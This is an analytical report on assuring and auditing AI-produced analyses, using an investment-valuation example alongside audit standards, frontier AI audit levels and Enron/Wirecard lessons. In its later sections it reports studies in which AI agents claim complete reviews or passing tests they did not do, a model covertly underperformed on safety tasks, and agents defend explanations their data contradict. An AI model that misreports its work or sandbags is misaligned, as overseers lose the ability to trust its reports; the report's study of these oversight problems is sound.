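A claim about the adviser's controls is much easier to attest. The adviser has written the controls down, so the practitioner has something to measure against. The adviser uses the same controls for many valuations, and they leave records such as access logs and approvals, so the practitioner can test a sample. She doesn't need a view on what the laboratory company is worth.

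According to *Can We Truly Audit AI?*, a guide by the accounting firm LBMC, outside auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around generative AI but not on its output, because the output varies. That is a good reason not to vouch for what the agent may write next, but a weaker one for not vouching for parts of a finished valuation. The finished valuation no longer changes, so whether its 300 facts match their sources doesn't depend on what the agent writes later.

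A control can work exactly as described and still miss most errors. Suppose 20 of the adviser's 100 draft valuations contain a serious error. The senior analyst reviews all 100 drafts but catches eight of the 20, so twelve wrong valuations reach clients. The practitioner can still truthfully report that the control operated every time.

The practitioner should also ask whether the review is well designed, but she will have little evidence unless someone has measured how many errors it catches. The adviser could measure this by planting known errors in some drafts. The fund would learn more from a report that analysts found 20 of 50 planted errors than from a report that they reviewed every draft.

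Firms that sell assurance sometimes blur the difference. PwC Canada's AI trust leader said that organisations had lacked a clear, independent way to "prove their AI is trustworthy" until the firm offered certification of how they manage AI (Consulting.ca's *PwC Canada launches new AI governance certification solution* (2026)). The audit firm Linford & Co writes that stakeholders can rely on an AI system when clear controls govern its outputs. Good controls are some evidence of good outputs, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many errors the controls catch. A fund that reads a controls opinion as support for the €133 million could overpay even if everything it was told was true.

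PwC UK (2025) provides formal assurance over the controls around AI and tests accuracy as a separate advisory service. Separating the two is more honest, but it leaves the client with only advice, rather than a formal opinion, on whether the system gives right answers.

### What existing schemes certify

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to govern its AI. Organisations that develop, provide or use AI can obtain a certificate. If the adviser had one, the fund would know that a certifier had examined how the adviser manages AI, but the certifier might not have seen this valuation.

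In July 2025, ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, published a companion standard for the certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006. It sets requirements for their competence, their conflicts of interest and how much time an audit should take. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) describes this as a new certification market that needs specific criteria for competence. Rules on audit time are useful in such a market because clients may prefer whichever certifier finishes soonest. The Journal of Accountancy reports a similar worry among American accountants about SOC reports on service companies' controls, where they warn that "fast and easy" services may sacrifice quality and objectivity.

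Large accounting firms are extending SOC reports to AI. KPMG's *Reimagining Controls Assurance with AI* (2026) announces SOC 2+, a reasonable-assurance opinion on an organisation's AI governance and controls. KPMG says its clients' customers increasingly ask how they can know that the AI serving them works properly. An opinion on governance gives them only part of the answer.

Some schemes do cover results. EY's *AI assessments*, written with two accountancy bodies, distinguishes assessments of governance, compliance with rules, and performance. It describes New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, every auditor will calculate the same ratio of 0.8. That calculation doesn't establish whether 0.8 is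 fair, and EY notes that Colorado and Illinois have different requirements for measuring bias.

*AI Accuracy*, by Sensiba, another accounting firm, proposes agreed-upon procedures for testing AI models because it argues that ordinary SOC reports don't check a model's logic or bias. In the valuation example, a practitioner could compare 60 facts with their sources and report how many matched, without giving a conclusion. This suits a fund that knows which checks it needs.

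### Assurance levels for AI developers

The developer of the model behind the agent could also be audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the safety and security practices of companies that build the most capable AI systems. It describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and gives cost estimates that it calls very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
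|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | We reproduced the company's own tests, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
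| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | The company carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Collusion between several parties, or tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though perhaps possible by late 2027 with heavy investment.

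The levels don't correspond exactly to those in accounting. An AAL-1 conclusion resembles the conclusion of a review of accounts and uses the same negative wording. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her, which a financial auditor isn't allowed to assume. AAL-4 is meant to detect the kind of organised deception that a properly conducted financial audit may miss.

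None of these audits would cover the laboratory company's valuation, but one of the paper's warnings applies to it. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a check on one part as a check on the whole. If an auditor tests a model in March and the adviser connects it to a new search tool in June, a valuation produced in October comes from a system that nobody has tested, even though the model is the same. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when important assumptions no longer hold.

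### The Illinois audit duty

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, the Act requires developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party every year to audit them.

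The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements on safety frameworks and disclosure, describe material deviations, and assess internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Act creates no private right to sue, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes, so anyone harmed by a careless audit would need another legal basis for a claim.

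Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended. This is an improvement over self-reporting, but the audit is still mainly about process. A developer could comply fully and still have a model that is dangerous or poor at valuing companies.

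### Whose criteria?

Several of these schemes depend partly on criteria written by the company under examination or by the firm that examines it.

| Scheme | Who sets the criteria |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An international committee, though each organisation writes its own AI policy |
| KPMG's SOC 2+ | The AICPA for the basic criteria, KPMG for the additional ones on AI |
| New York bias audit | The city |
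| Agreed-upon procedures | The parties to the engagement |
| Frontier AI audits | Regulators, industry, the company's own policies and the auditor |
| Illinois audit | The state for the topics, the developer for most of the content |

In Illinois, a developer's framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses those thresholds. An auditor can catch a breach more easily if the developer promised to stop work at an early warning sign than if it promised to "consider appropriate measures", so the audit could reward vague promises. Publishing the framework limits this somewhat, because outsiders can criticise a weak one.

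Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own criteria instead of checking only what the company has selected. This makes it harder for the company to choose a flattering test. But if two auditors choose different tests, their conclusions won't be comparable. To address this, they propose a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee auditors, with government approval of its standards.

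Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a joint report in which the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart discuss the same problem. According to the article, a lack of suitable criteria is one of the main obstacles to assurance on AI, and without them words such as "fairness" are open to individual interpretation. The report suggests that either the party responsible for the AI or the party hiring the practitioner could select the criteria, and that the hiring party should decide whether they suit its purposes. If the adviser hires the practitioner, it could both select the criteria and decide whether they are suitable. The fund would be better protected if it hired the practitioner itself.

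### Will suitable criteria develop?

Optimists can point to accounting, where detailed rules let auditors attest to profit even though profit depends on estimates and judgement. Work on similar rules for AI has begun. KPMG expects the next revision of the AICPA's trust services criteria to cover AI. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware predicts that, without US national standards, many narrow criteria for particular industries or technologies will become best practice. Robert Seamans of New York University thinks European rules may become the standard in practice.

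Rules of this kind could plausibly develop for much of the valuation. A professional body could specify how an agent must cite its sources, which outside records it must search and how it must show the effect of a lower growth rate. Practitioners could then attest that a valuation followed those rules, and funds could compare one adviser's valuations with another's.

But accounting rules made profit checkable partly by leaving out harder questions. A building's cost less depreciation is easy to verify because it isn't an estimate of what the building is worth. Accountants still have no agreed criteria for whether a company is well run or its shares are a good purchase, though they have had plenty of time and commercial reason to develop them. This suggests that the questions themselves are hard, and having an AI agent answer them doesn't change that.

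More precise wording helps only if people agree on what they want to measure. Two funds with different debts and plans may reasonably want different answers about the same company, so a single set of criteria for a "sound" recommendation would probably be wrong for at least one of them.

A track record could partly replace such criteria. Suppose the adviser claims that 120 of the agent's last 200 recommendations to buy earned more than the stock market over three years. With clear rules about which recommendations count and how to measure returns, a practitioner could give reasonable assurance on that claim. The record would be evidence about the agent's judgement in general, though not about this purchase. But a three-year record covers only recommendations made at least three years ago, and the adviser has probably replaced the agent since.

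## What must auditors do when their evidence comes from AI?

Practitioners can attest to only some of the claims in an AI-produced analysis, but auditors already use AI output as evidence for their opinions on company accounts, and they remain fully responsible for those opinions. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the AICPA expects the partner in charge to understand the AI tools the team uses, confirm that the firm has approved them, and make sure staff use them correctly.

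### What the tools do

Audit software has long searched ledgers using fixed rules, such as listing every entry posted at a weekend. Newer tools use machine learning to find entries that are unusual for that ledger. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) of Britain's six largest audit firms found that some had begun to use such tools on all of a company's journal entries or sales. When the FRC collected its evidence in 2024, the firms used generative AI only for chatbots and similar aids.

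The range has grown since then. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) mentions tools that draft work papers or check them for omissions. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (March 2026) describes firms as adopting generative and agentic AI "at pace". However, PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI* quotes an FRC director who still expected agents to follow later.

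The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes a hypothetical tool that chooses which sales contracts an auditor should test. A language model extracts terms that could affect when the company may count revenue, such as refunds and bonuses. It then evaluates the terms that need judgement, for example to decide whether the company has promised one service or several. A separate program turns the results into a score for each contract, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold. The model is instructed to ask a person when it is unsure.

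Regulators have published much more about what such tools can do than about how many audit opinions depend on them.

### The rules so far

In the United States, the main new rules are the PCAOB's amendments to AS 1105, on audit evidence, and AS 2301, on how auditors respond to risks. They apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies with calendar-year accounts they first affect the audit of the 2026 accounts. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) gives the board's reasons. The amendments concern software that analyses electronic information, and the board said they did not address specific questions about AI. An auditor who uses AI to test transactions therefore has the same duties as one who uses simpler software.

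A separate PCAOB standard, QC 1000, covers a firm's quality controls, including those over its technology. It takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*). The board eased some of the standard's requirements in September (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*).

The international rules are further behind. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* would change three standards and update the definition of audit evidence for digital information. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) targets the end of 2027 for the final versions. The board published the first of four guides on quality management for AI tools in November 2026, according to ISCA's *International News*. Another of the four, on how audit teams should use and oversee the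 tools, is due in spring 2027.

The FRC's guidance is not binding, but it gives the most detailed picture of what a regulator would like to see.

### Sixty entries out of two million

Suppose a retailer made 2 million journal entries last year. An AI tool scores each entry by how unusual it is, and 60 entries score above the firm's threshold. The auditor must show several things before she can rely on the result.

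She first needs evidence that the tool received the whole ledger. For each account, she can add all the entries to the opening balance and check that the total equals the closing balance. Two missing entries that cancel each other out would pass this test, so she should also look for gaps in the entry numbers. The FRC's example also requires the data to include the date, time, poster, description, value and accounts for each entry. If everyone in the finance department shares one login, the tool can't identify entries that the finance director posted herself.

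She must next consider the *reliability of the tool*. Her firm will usually have tested it centrally, and she has to show that she used an approved version on suitable data. A useful test would measure how many bad entries the tool catches, for example by planting some in old ledgers. The number of flags alone is weak evidence of reliability, because the firm chose the threshold and a lower one might have produced 600 flags.

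A tool that looks for unusual entries can also miss fraud that happens regularly. If a manager has invented sales at the end of every month for years, such entries are normal for that company. The firm in the FRC's example therefore combines its AI model with fixed rules that flag suspicious combinations of accounts, however common they are.

The auditor then investigates the 60 flagged entries. Under AS 2301, she should determine whether they indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls, individually or together. She can ask management about them, but management's answers aren't enough evidence on their own. She may be able to group similar entries. The PCAOB gives the example of differences between invoices and payments that all result from exchange rates and that the contracts allow. If the entries have nothing in common, she may have to examine each one separately.

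When an auditor selects particular items to test, AS 2301 requires her to determine whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement among the rest, which here are the 1,999,940 unflagged entries. If there is, she has to test those too, perhaps by sampling.

An auditor's findings on the flagged entries can change her view of the others. In the FRC's example, the tool flags some entries because their values are unusual for their description and time of posting. The team finds that these values are correct, which suggests that the more typical entries may be the odd ones. It examines those too and finds that the transactions are genuine but the company gave them the wrong description. The team would have missed this if it had stopped after clearing the flagged entries.

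Finally, the *audit file* must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement to understand the work, its results and the conclusions. The FRC suggests that the file should usually record:

- what the tool does and why the team used it
- the version, settings, data and any prompts
- how the team checked that the data was complete and accurate
- how the team used the output to reach its conclusion.

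The firm can keep the tool's development history and test results centrally, so that each team doesn't have to copy them into its file.

The FRC also lets teams judge whether to document every run of a tool or only the last. Documenting only the last avoids clutter, but a team could try four thresholds and keep the one that flagged the fewest items. A reviewer who saw only the final run could not tell. Recording the settings and number of flags for each run would take a few lines and largely fix this.

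### Why testing everything doesn't expose a forgery

Testing every entry removes the risk that a sample will miss the bad ones, but forged records can still agree with one another. If managers invent sales, a tool that compares invoiced quantities with shipped quantities will find that they match, because the managers made up both.

The PCAOB uses the same comparison to explain why a clean result for a whole population may not be enough. The auditor may also need to examine a sample of information from outside the company, such as customers' orders and payments. Even a comparison with outsiders' data can fail if the outsiders are involved in the fraud, as apparently happened when KPMG compared payment records with the statements of Wirecard's partners.

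Outside information often reaches the auditor through the company, for example as a PDF of a bank statement, and the company could have altered it. A new paragraph of AS 1105, .10A, therefore requires the auditor to find out where the information came from and what the company did with it. She must then test either whether the company changed it or the company's controls over it. For instance, she could compare an order in the company's system with the one the customer originally sent.

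The board softened this requirement before it took effect. Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), inspectors will not object if an auditor skips separate testing after concluding that there is no more than a "remote possibility" that someone has modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. This saves work on low-risk items. But the auditors who most need the test, those who trust management too much, are also the most likely to think that tampering is a remote possibility.

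Better evidence would come directly from the bank or customer. The IAASB is also revising its standard on external confirmations, but doesn't expect to finish until early 2028.

### Is a model like an expert?

Auditors often rely on experts in fields they don't know well, such as actuaries who estimate what a company owes its pensioners. International Standard on Auditing 620 requires the auditor to evaluate whether the expert is competent and objective, understand the field well enough to judge the work, and check the findings, methods and source data. The auditor remains responsible for the audit opinion.

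These rules don't formally apply to a model. The standard defines an expert as an individual or organisation with expertise outside accounting and auditing, and a journal-testing tool is neither a person nor working outside auditing. Regulators instead treat it as part of the firm's technology. The questions that auditors ask about experts are still useful, though the evidence for the answers is different:

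| What the auditor evaluates | Evidence about an actuary | Evidence about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Qualifications, experience and past work | Test results for this task and version |
| Objectivity | Ties to the company | Signs of bias in its outputs, and the supplier's ties to the company |
| Methods | The actuary's explanation and answers to questions | Explanations that may only approximate how the model works |
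| Source data | Whether it is complete and accurate | The same |

A firm can test a model more easily than an actuary, because few actuaries would agree to work through 1,000 contracts with known answers while the firm counted their mistakes. But a model that does well on those contracts may do worse on unfamiliar ones. An actuary will usually admit when a question is outside her field, whereas the FRC warns that language models can sound confident when they are wrong. Firms also usually can't inspect the training data for another company's model, so the FRC puts more weight on testing the output.

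Whether an approximate explanation is good enough depends on how the auditor uses the output. When a model flags a journal entry, she mainly needs to know which features made it unusual, because she will then examine the entry itself. If the model reports that a contract contains no refund clause, reading the contract is much more useful than an explanation.

Omissions are especially hard to notice because a model can cite sources only for what it includes in a summary. In the FRC's example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the auditor still has to read the minutes herself. This loses much of the time the tool could save, but it is probably the right choice until firms have good evidence that the summaries are complete.

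A model's mistakes can also spread further than a human expert's. An actuary's error may affect a handful of audits, while a flaw in a tool that a firm requires everyone to use could affect hundreds in the same year. The rules on using experts barely cover this risk, because they deal with one audit at a time. Testing the tool centrally and controlling new versions would address it better.

The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) reports that participants considered human oversight non-negotiable. In the journal example, however, the human initially sees only 60 of the 2 million entries. She can catch false alarms among those 60 fairly easily, but she can catch missed entries only by searching the rest.

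### How often are the tools wrong?

There appears to be no published error rate from 2025 or 2026 for an AI tool on live audits, and no published enforcement case in which an auditor's use of one was the deciding issue. The FRC stressed that its 2026 guidance was not a response to known deficiencies. The closest evidence comes from PCAOB inspections from 2020 to 2022, which found that some auditors had used data-analysis software without properly evaluating the company's information or the items the software had identified.

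The lack of cases is weak evidence that the tools work well, because the FRC's review found that none of the six firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the popular tools, typically to manage software licences. One firm reported usage against targets, which could encourage staff to use a tool whether or not it helps. Only two firms' certification forms explicitly listed a tool's limitations, and the firms were still adapting their certification to AI. They may have improved since 2024, but the IAASB still found large differences between firms in 2026.

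Error rates matter because a tool doesn't have to be perfect to improve an audit. The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors from a tool if overall audit risk is lower than with the alternative. Suppose 20 of a company's 5,000 contracts contain a problematic refund clause. An auditor who reads 50 contracts at random and never misreads one has only an 18% chance of seeing any of the 20. A tool that reads all 5,000 and misses 10% of such clauses would find 18 of the 20 on average.

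That comparison depends on the 10% figure being right for this company. If all 20 contracts use the same unfamiliar wording, the tool might miss every one. A firm therefore needs to know which kinds of contract its tool gets wrong, as well as how many.

Firms could collect some of this evidence when they first release a tool to a few teams, because those teams often also carry out the old procedure in full. Comparing the two sets of results would show which misstatements each method caught that the other missed, but not those that both missed.

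## Which lessons of audit failure apply to AI-produced analyses?

The failures at Enron and Wirecard suggest five rules for a practitioner asked to sign an AI-produced analysis. Some conditions that made these rules sensible in accounting don't hold for AI agents, so each rule needs testing before anyone adopts it. The valuation of the laboratory-equipment maker, which an adviser's agent produced for an investment fund, is a convenient test case.

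### Get evidence the preparer does not control

EY accepted letters from Wirecard's trustee instead of writing to the bank. In the valuation, the agent's description of its own work most closely resembles those letters. The agent may report that it read all 400 documents, but the adviser's server logs every file the agent opens, and the agent doesn't write that log.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports on their work with the agents' logs in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five reviewing tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, with few enough files for every model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line counted as reading the file. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, usually because they explicitly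 claimed a complete review. Agents that made this false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) gives a similar example from software work, in which an agent reported "All tests pass" but its log contained only searches of the test files.

Reading a log takes little effort, so this rule is easy to follow. But the adviser runs the server and could edit the log. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) lists several remedies, including a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The adviser could still rebuild the whole chain, so someone outside should hold a copy of the latest code.

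The adviser could also choose which logs and drafts to hand over. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of how PwC's monitoring missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

Even a complete log of what the agent did doesn't establish that the documents it read are genuine. To check that, the practitioner still has to write to the customer or the bank.

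### Take contradictions to the source

When Wirecard's trustee denied holding any money, EY asked Wirecard to explain. A practitioner would make a similar mistake if she noticed that the agent's €8 million cash figure disagreed with the company's annual report and only asked the agent why. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that agents may defend explanations that their own data contradict.

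An agent that changes its answer when challenged isn't much more reassuring than one that doesn't. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses on the same stock-market data, then gave them written criticism from other AI reviewers. Afterward, 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, but the estimates remained about as far apart as before. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports, and many copied them. On one hypothesis, 87% of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

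The practitioner still has good reason to ask the preparer. The adviser may know that the €8 million leaves out a one-off sale, and a practitioner who never asked would raise many false alarms. Brundage and colleagues want audited AI companies to have set opportunities to correct factual errors in draft findings, with their responses on record. Asking the preparer is compatible with the rule if the adviser only tells the practitioner where to look and she then looks for herself, which EY did not do at Wirecard.

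### Separate the checker's pay and appointment

Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose who audits AI systems, or that a central fund pay the auditors. They base this partly on the Gujarat experiment and on research showing that car owners favour lenient emissions testers. They also describe an audit of the hiring-software company Pymetrics in which the company helped frame the auditors' questions.

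For the valuation, a simpler solution is for the fund to hire the practitioner. A listed company's shareholders are too scattered to do this easily, but the fund is a single buyer that will bear the loss if the valuation is wrong. This works less well if the fund's managers earn a bonus for completing the purchase, because the people who need protection are then the fund's own investors. For audits of AI developers, Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators' funding pools, business customers or an industry levy could pay. They don't recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

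An accounting firm might also sell the fund the valuation and then sign off on it, checking its own work as Andersen did at Enron. A law could ban this, but minimum rules may not be enough. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that New York's law on hiring tools gives auditors an incentive to meet only its minimum independence requirements, which can make a weak audit look rigorous.

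The person who writes an AI checker's instructions may influence its conclusions, even though the checker earns no fee and can't lose a client. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts almost 5,000 times on three datasets and varied how the instructions described the hypothesis. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the instructions strongly encouraged the analyst to find support than when they called the hypothesis implausible. The instructions still shifted the results among runs that a separate AI auditor had approved.

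The adviser can also choose which run to show. If each run has a 25% chance of recommending the purchase, an adviser who runs the agent ten times has a 94% chance of getting at least one such recommendation (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The practitioner therefore needs to know who is paying her, who wrote the instructions, and how many runs there were.

### Let a technical reviewer stop the signature

Andersen's partners overruled Carl Bass and later removed him from Enron's work. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) cites crewed spaceflight, where managers gave lower-level staff more power to veto a decision if they noticed a problem.

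Gao and Xiao built a similar rule into a system of AI agents that re-analyses published studies. One agent writes the code and another reviews it, and the system produces no results while a serious objection remains open. Across ten studies, the reviewers raised five serious objections and about 40 lesser ones. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test. Another had let the real effect into a placebo test, which should find no effect. Both errors would have produced plausible numbers, and the AI reviewer caught them before a person did.

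This is encouraging, but nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. A veto also protects users only if the preparer can't remove whoever holds it. Enron had to ask Andersen to remove Bass, whereas an adviser could replace an AI reviewer or soften its instructions without asking anyone. It would be safer to give the veto to a named person at the practitioner's firm and to record every change to the AI reviewer in the file. That person would sometimes block a sound valuation, and would probably do so too often if blamed for missed errors but never for delays.

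### Have outsiders re-inspect signed work

Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors subject to PCAOB inspection did better audits than auditors, mostly foreign, whom the PCAOB was not allowed to inspect. AI may make re-inspection the cheapest of the five rules to follow. Gao and Xiao's experiment with 150 agents cost $1,558, while the human study they modelled it on took 343 researchers and about 27 years' worth of work. Gao and Xiao's re-analyses of published studies cost $28 to $96 each.

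However, a second run won't necessarily give the same answer. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found differences between runs with identical settings, and recommends many runs with models from at least two providers. If an inspector's rerun gives a lower value for the laboratory company, it may have used a lower growth rate rather than exposed an error in the first figure. The inspector would have to judge which growth rate has better support.

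Repeated runs better show how much a conclusion depends on such choices. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had agents re-estimate the main claims of 324 finance papers using many defensible methods. On average, only 25% of the methods produced an effect that was in the published direction and statistically significant at the 10% level. They caution that a credible finding need not survive every method, since some methods add noise.

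Agreement between runs can also be misleading. All 150 agents in the stock-market experiment estimated trends with the same basic kind of regression. In the human study, 58% of teams used an approach that no agent tried.

### Who would do the inspecting?

Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board that would keep updating audit methods, because they think fixed standards for AI become outdated too quickly. They want auditors to examine how a company develops a system as well as the finished product. Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board that could set independence rules and discipline auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that their version of the PCAOB could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Farley and Lansang (2025) also draw on financial auditing to argue for mandatory AI audits under government oversight.

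American legislators have mostly taken up a different model, the independent verification organisation. In the version that Fathom promotes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets safety outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to check whether AI systems meet them. AI companies volunteer for the checks in return for a trusted label and more legal certainty.

Most of these measures are at an early stage. Virginia passed a law in April 2026 that only orders a study of the idea, according to Fathom (2026). Connecticut's legislature later approved a voluntary pilot, Fathom announced. A California bill sponsored by Fathom would create a commission to write standards for AI auditors, with the power to suspend them, according to a State Assembly analysis. In Congress, a discussion draft from June 2026 would have verifiers report dangerous systems to federal and state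 attorneys general, according to Fathom. Fathom also supports the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would license competing verifiers and hold them accountable alongside the AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the revised bill, which is not yet law, sets no binding federal safety standards.

Competition could encourage verifiers to develop better methods. But if companies choose their own verifier, competition could also reward the most lenient one, as the old system did in Gujarat, unless the licensing body reviews the verifiers' work and punishes bad checks. The verifiers would examine AI systems, mainly for catastrophic risks under the federal proposals, and would not re-inspect a signed opinion on one company's valuation. That job would fall to whoever supervises the practitioner.

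### Checkers that share the preparer's errors

A bank that confirms a balance has its own records and is unlikely to repeat a mistake by the company's bookkeeper. An AI checker may have learned from much the same material as the agent it checks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect by asking AI models which of two answers was better. They converted *n* checkers whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

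equivalent number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

These are their results for 400 pairs of answers. Frontier models are the most capable models, and open-weight models are models anyone can download.

| Checkers | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent checkers | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
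| Three frontier models from different companies | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models had the most accurate majority vote, so shared errors are no reason to prefer weak checkers. But shared errors do make agreement between models less informative. If two models are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second model will be wrong on about 60% of the items the first gets wrong. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 8%.

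Buying the checker from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different providers as between models from one provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different kind of AI judge tended to make the same mistakes as language models.

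Human auditors also share training and blind spots, so AI models differ from them in this respect only by degree. Still, a practitioner will usually learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as the original contract, than from a second model's opinion.

### Analyses with no bank to ask

Double-entry bookkeeping records each sale at least twice, once as revenue and once as cash or money the customer owes, and the customer keeps its own record of the purchase. Anyone who invents a sale has to make all these records agree. The agent's assumption of 3% growth has no matching entry, and no outsider can confirm it. The rule about independent evidence therefore applies to the facts behind the forecast, but not to the forecast itself.

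Even an analysis of past data can be hard to check without the original materials. In a study of finance papers, Gao and Xiao reproduced 42% of the main estimates that reported an effect in a particular direction. Their success rate was 46 percentage points higher when they could find the authors' data or code, but they found these for only 20 of the 324 papers. Careful authors may be more likely to share their materials, which could explain part of the gap. An adviser who expects anyone to check a valuation should save the documents, instructions, model version and log when the agent runs, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

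### Does the preparer's intent matter?

Audits are worst at catching deception, which is designed to pass their checks. Accidental errors are easier to catch. If the agent copies a figure from the wrong column, the annual report still contains the right one, and comparing the analysis with the report will expose the mistake.

AI errors may fall somewhere in between. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that training can make models more sensitive to what graders seem to reward. If graders reward reports that look complete, a model may learn to write such reports whether or not it has done the work. Its errors would then be unusually likely to pass a quick review, even if the model did not intend to deceive anyone. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some tasks without saying so.

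A practitioner therefore doesn't need to decide whether an agent can intend to deceive, but she shouldn't assume its errors are as easy to catch as typing mistakes. The adviser's intent matters more, because an adviser who wants the sale to go ahead can steer the agent, and liability to outsiders often depends on intent.

### Would ordinary checks be enough?

A sceptic could reply that most errors are honest, so recalculating the spreadsheet and looking up the citations would catch nearly all of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues provide some support for the claim that most errors are honest. In the test they studied, nine AI agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed an integrity check, but overt cheating was rare. The researchers then checked 256 numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported ones were in the agent's files but came from the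 wrong experiment, measure or run. Most of these were probably mix-ups, though an agent that deliberately picked a flattering number from another run would leave the same trace.

The second part of the reply depends on what the check tests. A program that checked only that a number appeared somewhere in the agent's files would have passed 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. In the valuation, for example, €8 million might appear in the annual report as the cash flow of a different year.

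Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also tests whether the surrounding words point to the right source. It certified 85 numbers, only about a quarter of those it examined, and human reviewers could trace 78 of the 85. The reviewers could also trace most of the numbers it didn't certify, so a person should look up an uncertified number before calling it wrong. An AI verifier confirmed more of the sound numbers but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

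Ordinary checks can therefore catch many errors if they test where a number came from. Getting independent evidence and going back to the source help against honest mistakes as well as deception, and they usually cost little. Paying the reviewer separately and giving them a veto matter most when somebody wants a particular answer, which is likely in a €120 million purchase and much less likely in a routine internal summary.
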